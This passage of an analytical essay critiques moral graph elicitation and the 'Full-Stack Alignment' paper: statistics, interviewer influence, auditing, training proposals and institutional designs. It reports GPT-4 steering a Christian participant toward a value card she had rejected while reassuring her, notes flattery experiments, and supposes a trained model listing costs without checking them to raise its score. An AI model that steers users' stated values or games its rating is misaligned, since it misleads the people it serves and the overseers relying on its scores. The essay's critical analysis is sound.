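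They also say that values converged across the political spectrum, but give no results by party. Overall satisfaction would still be 89% if only 35% of one tenth of the participants were satisfied, as long as 95% of the rest were. They do show that people whose first message sounded ideological felt just as well represented as the others. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats endorsed the same values.

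Other results are ambiguous. Participants approved 38.2% of the values that came from their own question and 38.3% of those from other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish a question about abortion from one about homework, which would undermine the claim that they give precise guidance. Finding only one cycle is also weak evidence of consistency. With 100 arrows among 85 values, the graph has few closed loops in which a cycle could occur, and even with random directions, a loop of three arrows would be a cycle only a quarter of the time.

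Moral graphs may help find experienced people's insights without anyone having to appoint experts. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. However, only about 13 of those conversations (22%) produced that value, and the result covers one value on one question.

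The team also ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, and its own method scored higher than Polis on every legitimacy question the team compared. But the researchers had invented the method they were testing, and participants had just spent 15 minutes with an attentive chatbot. The experiments on flattery showed that people can rate a conversation highly because it was pleasant. *Full-Stack Alignment*, from December 2025, still uses this trial as its main worked example and leaves open whether the method works with larger and more diverse populations.

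### The interviewer's influence and the meaning of "wiser"

One published transcript shows how the interviewer, GPT-4, can change an answer. A Christian participant said that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. GPT-4 asked her several questions about her own life, then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow theirs would violate her own faith. GPT-4 assured her that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users, although the study was meant to build a shared target for AI models. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her without offering a revised one.

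Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to something personal. But the participant had a clear view, and the card replaced it with religious tolerance, which she had explicitly rejected. The winning value in that part of the graph went further in the same direction, towards a personal relationship with faith and the importance of conscience. Many people would prefer that value to hers, but that preference is a moral position, and the procedure helped to produce it.

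The definition of "wiser" has a similar effect, because it rewards values that balance several concerns and so disadvantages people who think one duty overrides all others. The method also treats statements as ideological if they aim to justify one social order over another, and interviewers look for the personal value underneath. That definition covers "women should have the vote". An interviewer might find a value such as equal respect behind the statement, but the political demand itself would be lost.

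*Full-Stack Alignment* defends such restrictions by comparing them to a grammar, which determines the form of sentences but not what people say. The comparison works for the rule that a value must be more than a means to an end, but not for a format that has no place for the Christian participant's main point. A better defence is that every method includes some moral view. Counting clicks, for instance, gives an impulse the same weight as a conviction. In moral graph elicitation the standard is at least explicit, and participants could answer no to any story.

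Their answers may still have depended on how the stories were written, since GPT-4 was instructed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people and that nobody yet knows how much. Researchers could measure this by giving half the participants a story in which the person moves the other way, from curiosity to discipline. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's skill at storytelling. Researchers could also test the interviews by having two different AI models interview the same people and comparing the cards.

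### Auditing the graph and training on it

Anyone with the arrows can recompute the scores and trace a winning value back to the conversations behind it. A critic can also read a card and argue with it, which isn't possible with a click. But GPT-4 conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, helped merge similar ones, proposed the contexts and wrote the stories. An auditor who repeated these steps with a different model might get different cards and a different graph. The result is therefore easier to discuss than a reward model but harder to reproduce than a simple vote.

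Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model in the 2024 study, but they propose a method. A system would identify the context at each point in a conversation and find the highest-scoring value for it. People or another AI model would then rate responses by how well they follow that value's card, and the system would train on the ratings. A card with the instruction to look for costs the user hasn't considered gives raters more guidance than the word "helpful". But training would again aim to raise a score, so a model could learn to list costs without checking whether they are correct. The system also has to identify the context correctly. If it classifies the café user's question as a request for comfort, it will follow the wrong card.

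### Thick values for institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment*, whose authors include people from both earlier teams, argues that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough if the institutions around them pursue other goals. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures daily active users and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step discards part of what the user cared about. The paper proposes giving systems and institutions thick models of value, which represent a value along with its reasons and social context.

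According to the paper, plain text doesn't meet this standard. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot told only to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning. This criticism is fair for one-line principles but weaker for long rulebooks, such as Anthropic's 84-page constitution, which have room for reasons.

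The paper claims to demonstrate its approach in five areas, though it also describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

| Area | Existing work | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | The values cards from the 2024 trial | Assistants that protect lasting values from passing impulses |
| Social norms | Models in which artificial agents learn norms from others' behaviour | Moderators that recognise when a minority is reclaiming a slur |
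| Negotiation | Theories of fair agreement | AI negotiators that make binding commitments to values |
| Markets | A design for intermediaries that represent consumers | Payment according to how much a service helps its customers flourish |
| Regulation | The 2024 moral graph | AI representatives that respond to companies' plans at machine speed |

The regulation proposal depends on AI representatives correctly predicting what people would endorse in situations nobody has asked them about. This is harder than what the Habermas Machine does, because it only makes predictions about a question people have just written about.

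The market proposal is the most concrete. An intermediary would negotiate with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users and pay the company according to how much the users benefit, judged by their own values. If 10,000 users each pay €10 a month and half of that depends on a measure of their flourishing, the company has €50,000 a month at stake. It could earn that money by improving users' lives, but influencing how they describe their lives may be cheaper. The paper lists how to design measures that resist such manipulation as an open question.
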